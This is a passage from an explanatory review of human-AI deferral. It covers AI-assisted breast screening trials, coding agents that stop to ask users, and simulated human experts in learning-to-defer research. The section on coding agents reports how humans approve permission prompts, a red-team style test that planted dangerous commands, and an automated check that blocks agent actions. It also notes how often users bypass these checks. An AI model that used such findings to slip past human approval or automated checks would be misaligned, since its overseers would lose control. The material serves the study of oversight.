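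An untagged scan is therefore more likely to show cancer. When at least one radiologist used the AI software, the program found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans tagged normal (about one in 7,700) and 1,659 in 105,848 untagged scans (about one in 64). A radiologist who understands this should look harder at an untagged scan, whereas clinicians in the respiratory failure study may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent.

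Two radiologists read each scan independently, and a conference reviews it if either finds it suspicious. Each radiologist could use the AI software or an ordinary viewer for any scan. The control group consisted of the scans for which neither used the AI software.

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
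| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The raw figures are misleading because some radiologists checked the tags before choosing a viewer. They read the scans tagged normal with the AI software and switched to their usual program for the others, partly because annotations made there were easier to share at the conference. As a result, the control group had a disproportionate number of suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the scans according to who read them and whether they had a tag.

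After the correction, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and about the same number of recalls (2.5% fewer). Without the correction, it had 16% more recalls, so the recall result depends heavily on the correction. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a 0.8% difference in cancer detection. But the interval for that difference was −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check doesn't rule out a remaining bias about two-thirds as large as the 17.6% increase.

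More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have caused harm. The study hasn't yet shown whether fewer cancers appear between screenings. Finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

PRAIM cannot separate how radiologists responded to a missing tag from the effects of sorting, because they chose the viewer after seeing the tags. Even the control group therefore includes scans whose readers knew the AI had not tagged them as normal. The AI group also had the safety net, whose alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, while the total adjusted gain was 1.0 per 1,000. Unless the second radiologist would have caught many of those 204 cancers anyway, the alerts account for most of the gain, and closer reading of untagged scans can't have added much.

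The reading times are also inconclusive. The median was 16 seconds for a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds for one on which the AI abstained, and 99 seconds for one in the safety net. The researchers couldn't time the control group, so it is unclear whether radiologists skimmed the scans tagged normal, studied the untagged ones more closely, or needed less time for easy scans.

The normal tag may have made radiologists less careful. Among scans tagged normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group's tagged scans instead of 20. But these figures are unadjusted, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance on a simple test.

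Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged normal. Radiologists would read 56.7% fewer scans, recalls would be 15% lower than in the control group, and the gain in cancers found would shrink only slightly, to 16.7%. This calculation is a replay and relies on the invariance assumption. One in 70 of the scans radiologists read would show a cancer, up from one in 160, and experiments on rare targets suggest that this change could affect how they read.

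### MASAI: a score that sets the number of readers

In the Swedish trial, a computer randomly assigned about 53,000 women to AI-supported screening and another 53,000 to ordinary double reading. The same radiologists read scans from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose which group's to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software gave each scan in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

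The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. Their instructions were to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they weren't deciding on the score alone.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) wanted the score to change how radiologists read, which would violate the invariance assumption. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, they write that they aimed to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk.

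The score sorted the scans extremely well. These are the results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI-supported group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. These added interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

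| | AI-supported | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's main goal of showing that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it is better.

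The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the reported rates, there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other group. If the AI-supported group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening and the rest from fewer appearing afterwards. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early is the purpose of the program, but some might never have caused harm.

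MASAI is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works. It cannot separate the effect of the radiologists' response to the score from the effect of the sorting, because the two groups differed in the score, the marks and the number of radiologists. The software also didn't score the control group's scans, so the published results contain no comparison of similar scans read with and without a visible score.

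Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told the news site AuntMinnieEurope that her team is now running the AI on the control group's scans (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). This would let the team check whether radiologists who saw a low score raised fewer false alarms on low-risk scans than radiologists who saw no score.

The number of readers will still confound the comparison, since one radiologist read the low-risk scans in the AI-supported group and two read them in the control group. Comparing only the first reader's decisions would help, although a radiologist may read a scan differently knowing that nobody else will check it. The analysis should give a good estimate for false positives, but there is very little data to compare for missed cancers, since six were found among 30,464 scans.

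Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's results from radiologists during the initial reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI could only send additional scans to the conference. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI increased cancer detection by 4%, compared with 29% in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that giving radiologists the AI's information as they read may explain part of this gap, but the studies also used different software and rules for double reading.

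### Coding agents that stop and ask

Some of the best usage data outside medicine comes from AI coding agents. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, works through a task on its own and sometimes stops to ask the user a question. This resembles deferral, except that the agent usually leaves a single decision to the user and then continues.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 interactive sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval for an action (11%).

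People who had used the agent for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let it act without any approvals also rose with experience, from about 20% to more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however they supervised it.

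These figures are something like a deferral rate, but they don't measure the gain from deferring, because nobody recorded whether users' answers were good or what the agent would have done without them. The data therefore can't be used to separate how users respond to being asked from the kinds of task in which the agent asks.

The evidence is better for permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action such as running a command. A product setting triggers these prompts, not the model's uncertainty. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This difference alone doesn't show that users approve prompts carelessly, since most commands are safe and a plan gives people more to disagree with.

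To test for carelessness, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though testers who click through quickly would also reach 50 prompts sooner. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 that it let through, testers caught six, so having people as a second line of defense would have added almost nothing. (The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts with the automated check.)

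The check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route, and otherwise asks the user. Cursor, another coding tool, reports that a similar feature interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of the chats that use it. People might take a rare warning much more seriously than a routine prompt they see many times a day. Anthropic gives no figures on how well users judge the actions they are still asked about, though such figures would be the closest match to the experiments on deferral.

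### What field data add and what they lack

People at work can change which cases reach them, which participants in an experiment mostly can't do. The German radiologists saw the tags before choosing their software. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point bypassed the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. Experiments on how carefully people answer prompts have little bearing on users who have turned the prompts off.

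Field data also cover months of practice. In MASAI, radiologists found 20% more cancers in the AI-supported group than in the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives about 57% more among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it as they heard the results for women they had recalled. The increase could also be due to chance, and part of it comes from a drop in the control group's detection rate, from 5.1 to about 4.6 per 1,000, which learning to use the AI can't explain. Lång and colleagues warn that longer experience could instead make radiologists rely too much on the AI.

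Live cases can differ from the stored cases that designers used to set up a system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, a shift in the data required them to reset its thresholds. In a deferral system, a shift like this could change how many cases people receive, and which ones.

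The main drawback of studying systems in use is that the right answer is often unknown. In a screening program, unlike in a replay of past cases, researchers can check a reading only if the woman is recalled or develops cancer later. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the women concerned had cancer. When a coding agent asks which approach the user prefers, there may be no right answer at all.

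The lack of a suitable control group is easier to fix. A screening program could hide the "normal" tags in randomly chosen sessions while the software still scores every scan and everything else stays the same. In those sessions, a missing tag would give radiologists no information about the scan. Comparing how they read untagged scans in sessions with tags and scans the software would have left untagged in sessions without them would isolate their response to the AI's abstention. At the German rate of one cancer in 64 untagged scans, reliably detecting a 10% change in cancers found would take a little over 100,000 such scans in each arm, or slightly more than PRAIM had in total.

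## Why learning-to-defer papers rarely test with people

Researchers who devise new deferral rules usually test them without live participants. They have nothing like the resources of a national screening program, which can supply 100,000 scans for each arm of an experiment.

In 2023, Hemmer and colleagues knew of only two earlier behavioral experiments on delegation by an AI, one by Bondi and colleagues and one by Fügener and colleagues. Only Bondi's participants received deferred cases, because Fügener's team worked out the effect of deferral afterwards. Neither system had learned anything about the participants' abilities. Hemmer and colleagues write that methods that do learn this had been tested only on synthetic answers or on answers collected without AI.

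Punzi and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on learning to defer. When they sum up the benefits of such systems, they cite two studies with human subjects: Hemmer's experiment and one on how people perceive the performance and credibility of an AI that abstains. They also write that the benefit of the reject option in work with people "has never been thoroughly investigated". But their survey isn't a count of user studies, and they favored highly cited papers and major conferences, so they may have missed experiments published elsewhere.

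As late as August 2026, Pesenti and colleagues referred to "a handful of studies" on the cognitive side of learning to defer. They discuss three, one of which, by Banerjee and colleagues, used a neural network in place of the doctor. The true number is higher but still small, since they leave out the randomized study of clinicians and the face-matching experiment, among others.

Recent papers on methods use simulated experts or recorded answers instead of participants. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, create ten synthetic experts. For pictures in ten classes, each expert is always right about eight classes and always wrong about the other two. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* uses synthetic experts and recorded CIFAR-10H answers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware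 Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, calculate human accuracy from a fatigue curve, and Mou and colleagues calculate it from curves of accuracy over time. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, test on datasets, with simulated experts whose skills drift.

Five papers from three research groups are too few to establish what the whole field does, and there are exceptions, such as the 20-person pilot by Strong and colleagues. But three of the five papers are about changes in human performance, so there was more reason than usual to check how people behave.

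### The reasons authors give

Authors mostly write about the cost of collecting human answers for training, and Punzi and colleagues call the need for these answers a significant drawback. Ideally, the answers come from the person who will later use the system, so a hospital would need each radiologist to label a whole training set. Ramgolam and colleagues describe collecting labels from many experts as "often impractical and prohibitively expensive". Mou and colleagues write that existing datasets lack the data they need: CIFAR-10H has human labels only for its 10,000 test images, and the X-ray and hate-speech datasets they use don't record any individual's answers over time.

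These are reasons it's hard to train a system on human answers. They don't explain the lack of live tests, because a system trained on synthetic answers could still defer to real people when it is tested.

Another reason Ramgolam and colleagues give for using synthetic experts is to have a "controlled and reproducible environment". This also lets them control how much deferral can help. They note that a system rarely defers to very weak experts and that near-perfect experts make the classifier redundant, so they set the experts' accuracy at about 80%, where deferral is useful. They also deliberately used a small, fallible network for the classifier, which they describe as common practice in the field.

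Researchers can't choose the performance gap between live people and a model, and dividing cases between the two may bring no gain. Even in simulation, when Zhang and colleagues kept their simulated people above 80% accuracy throughout, dividing the cases was no better than giving them all to one or the other.

### Reasons they leave unstated

Researchers can reuse stored answers to test every deferral method, but they would have to collect live answers again for each method and deferral rate. This is because each method picks its own cases to defer, and in the galaxy experiment, people judged the same picture differently depending on what else was in the batch. Zhang and colleagues compare five methods on four datasets and train each one three times from different random starting points, so testing them live at five deferral rates would take 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 300 sets of sessions.

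Simulation also makes very large samples possible. Mou and colleagues score each trained model for everyday pictures on 20,000 simulated sequences of 50 pictures, or one million pictures in total. Annotators in CIFAR-10H labeled 200 pictures per session. At that rate, if the model deferred half of the million pictures, people would need 2,500 sessions to label them.

Another likely reason is that much of the field's work consists of training losses and proofs, which need no participants. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, for example, proves that if a system does well on the paper's training loss, the system and its experts together will have an error rate close to the lowest possible. Dang and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is how much worse a system does over $T$ cases than the best fixed rule would have done in hindsight. Under their assumptions,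 regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so halving the bound on average regret per case takes eight times as many cases. Under a more favorable condition, the bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes four times as many. An experiment with people could not confirm or refute such a theorem, though it could show whether the assumptions hold.

Specialists are also scarce, and experiments with people need ethical approval, which takes time but not necessarily years. Pesenti and colleagues' approval from their university's ethics board has a reference number beginning with 2026, and their paper is dated August 31, 2026, so they probably went from approval to finished paper within eight months.

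### What one comparison costs

In the camera-trap experiment, a deferral notice raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. To check this with separate groups, one that sees the notice and one that doesn't, a researcher needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent judgments in each group, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the difference if it is real. For 58.4% and 61.9%, $n$ is about 3,060, or about 153 people who judge 20 pictures each.

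However, 20 judgments by one person aren't independent, since some people are better at the task than others. If any two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the number of people needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 300 per group, or 600 in all. If the true effect is half as large, the study needs roughly four times as many people.

Bondi and colleagues needed only 198 people because each person saw all four messages. By the same calculation, comparing two messages takes about 146 people in total if each person sees both. Showing each message to a separate group takes about four times as many people, but it avoids the contrast between marked and unmarked pictures that makes the original result harder to interpret.

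It would still be cheap. The camera-trap participants earned £7 for 80 pictures, about 9p each, so 600 people judging 20 pictures each would earn about £1,050 in total. Pesenti and colleagues spent even less. They needed 210 people according to their power analysis, and they recruited 300 at £1.20 each, with a £5 bonus for the best 15. The whole experiment cost £435 before the recruitment platform's fees.

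For everyday pictures, then, the number of comparisons explains the lack of live tests better than the price of human answers does. Twenty-five groups of 300 would take 7,500 people, and 300 groups of that size would take 90,000. A researcher could avoid most of this by testing only the new method and its closest rival, at one deferral rate.

Even a single comparison is difficult with specialists. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study each received $50 for nine cases. With one judgment per case and the same correlation, detecting a 3.5-point change would take about 480 clinicians per group. The study would need more than 950 clinicians in total, compared with the 259 who took part, and the gift cards would cost nearly $48,000.

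### Simulating people who change

Several papers from 2026 try to make simulated people more realistic by letting their accuracy vary. Zhang and colleagues use a curve that rises as a person warms up and falls as they tire. In one of their examples, where every case goes to the person, accuracy starts at 80%, soon peaks at 95%, drops to about 73% halfway through the session, and ends near 50%. Only deferred cases add to the person's workload, so each deferral slightly raises or lowers their accuracy on later cases, and the system learns to account for this. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, the system's accuracy averaged over all coverage levels was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best competing method.

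The simulated people's chance of being right depends only on how many cases they have already handled. They forget nothing and find every picture equally hard. Zhang and colleagues drew each simulated person's accuracy curve at random from preset ranges instead of fitting it to a real person. They acknowledge that their evaluation relies on simulated performance. As a check, they applied a published curve from 1997 to a task of classifying colon tissue. In that curve, radiologists' rate of correct recalls on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The researchers' method still did best, which shows that it can cope with a decline of that shape, but the radiologists in 1997 weren't receiving cases from a deferral system.

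Dang and colleagues let experts come and go and let their reliability change from case to case. The system learns only whether the decision maker it chose was right. This is more realistic than a fixed team whose answers are all known, but the proof assumes that each expert's reliability at every moment is set before the system makes its random choices. The proof therefore applies to an annotator who is always worse after lunch, but not to one who gets careless because the system has just sent her 40 similar cases.

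Workload can also affect how long it takes to get a human answer. In content moderation, posts may wait in a queue for a reviewer. Dang and colleagues cite Lykouris and Weng (2024) on human review with "endogenous delays", meaning delays that depend on the system's decisions.

### Drift curves from real annotators

The simulation by Mou and colleagues has a closer link to real people. Their simulated person answers the picture at position $t$ correctly with probability $p_t$, whatever the picture shows. The best rule is then to defer when

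$$p_t \;\geq\; \max_k \mathbb{P}(y=k\mid x).$$

This is selective prediction with a moving threshold. While the person is 98% accurate, the model keeps only the pictures it is more than 98% sure of. If the person's accuracy drops to 60%, the model keeps every picture it is more than 60% sure of. Time matters only if the person is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the model on the same kind of picture. The simulation doesn't include the person's strengths and weaknesses on particular cases.

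The system has to estimate $p_t$. One version has a separate deferral output for each of the 50 positions in a sequence. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one picture to the next. This network also takes as input whether the person was right on the last picture deferred to them. When the model doesn't defer a picture, the system learns nothing new about the person, so it keeps using the old result.

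The curves come from CIFAR-10H, which records the order in which each of 2,571 crowd workers labeled 200 pictures. Mou and colleagues found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second, and chose three for the experiment. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers labeled the same pictures accurately, so harder pictures don't explain the drops.

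| Annotator | Change during the session | Standard method | Recurrent network | Gain with the annotator's real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | almost perfect for 120 pictures, then a collapse | 90.4% | 93.7% | +3.8 points |
| 1004 | a brief drop to about 15%, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | +1.8 points |
| 54 | early improvement, a later decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | +0.8 points |

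The accuracies are for the whole team and come from simulated answers. For the right-hand column, the researchers replayed the 200 answers each annotator actually gave, which also reflect how hard each picture was. The gains were about the same size as in the simulation, and those for annotators 454 and 1004 were statistically significant.

The human model is based on data from real workers, but only three of the 2,571, selected because their accuracy changed a lot. Only 0.7% of the workers declined by more than 10 points, and the average worker was 94.9% accurate. A method that helps with annotator 454 might not help with most of the others.

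The replay is also not fully independent, because it uses the same real answers that supplied the curves. The system was trained on annotator 454's pattern and then tested on the same pattern. Withholding all feedback about the person's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing in advance when each annotator would perform worse, which nobody would know at the start of a new session. Feedback helped more when the simulated person departed from the learned pattern, but it still added only 0.58 points for annotator 454 during a temporary 15-point drop.

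A more basic mismatch with deferral is that the annotators labeled every picture, with no AI involved. The simulation advances time with each picture whether or not the system defers, so the person is just as tired at picture 40 after 39 deferrals as after none. A real system that sent annotator 454 only a quarter of the pictures might postpone or prevent the collapse.

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues had to extrapolate further from the data. They started with a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which measured how closely each preliminary report matched the final version. The match got worse during the day and partly recovered around lunch. Mou and colleagues read the averages off the published charts and rescaled them to a range of 69.5% to 88.5%, taken from three radiologists' performance on another set of X-rays.

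They then found that the drift was "too small to change the deferral decision over the week", so allowing for a radiologist's fatigue would have made no difference to who reads which scan. They therefore doubled the differences between days and multiplied those within a day by three or six, which produced a hypothetical radiologist whose accuracy swings between about 50% and 100%. With this radiologist, the new method raised the area under the ROC curve to 0.837, from 0.792 with the standard method. They call this a stress test and warn against reading it as an estimate of real performance.

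### What simulation can settle

In a simulation, unlike a live experiment, researchers know the person's true accuracy at every moment, so they can check whether a rule adapts when it should. They can also change one condition at a time. When Mou and colleagues delivered feedback only every tenth step, for example, team accuracy on the everyday pictures fell by about 0.2 points at most. A rule that can't follow a simple simulated decline is unlikely to work with a real person, and researchers can discard it without taking up anyone's time. It would also be wrong to exhaust radiologists who are reading real patients' scans just to test a new rule.

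Researchers can find some problems without participants. Once a system classifies someone as tired and stops deferring to them, it no longer receives their answers, so it can't detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also say that tests with real clinicians or moderators are necessary before any high-stakes use.

But simulated people respond to deferral only in the ways that researchers have programmed, and live participants have already behaved differently. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated "rapid fatigue" setting, accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, whereas Pesenti and colleagues found no significant change in live participants' accuracy over 150 deferred galaxy pictures (p = 0.671). The mix of classes did affect those participants, but neither the fatigue model nor the drift model includes it. In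 Salehi and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people got better at telling faces apart when the system deferred more often.

The galaxy study is a weak test of fatigue because the researchers kept it short to avoid tiring people, and a full day of reading scans is surely harder. Still, the fatigue models assume such large declines that a small experiment could test them. One group could judge 80 deferred pictures and then 20 more, while a second group judges only those last 20. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% on the shared pictures would take fewer than 30 people per group, and paying everyone at the camera-trap rate would cost a little over £300.
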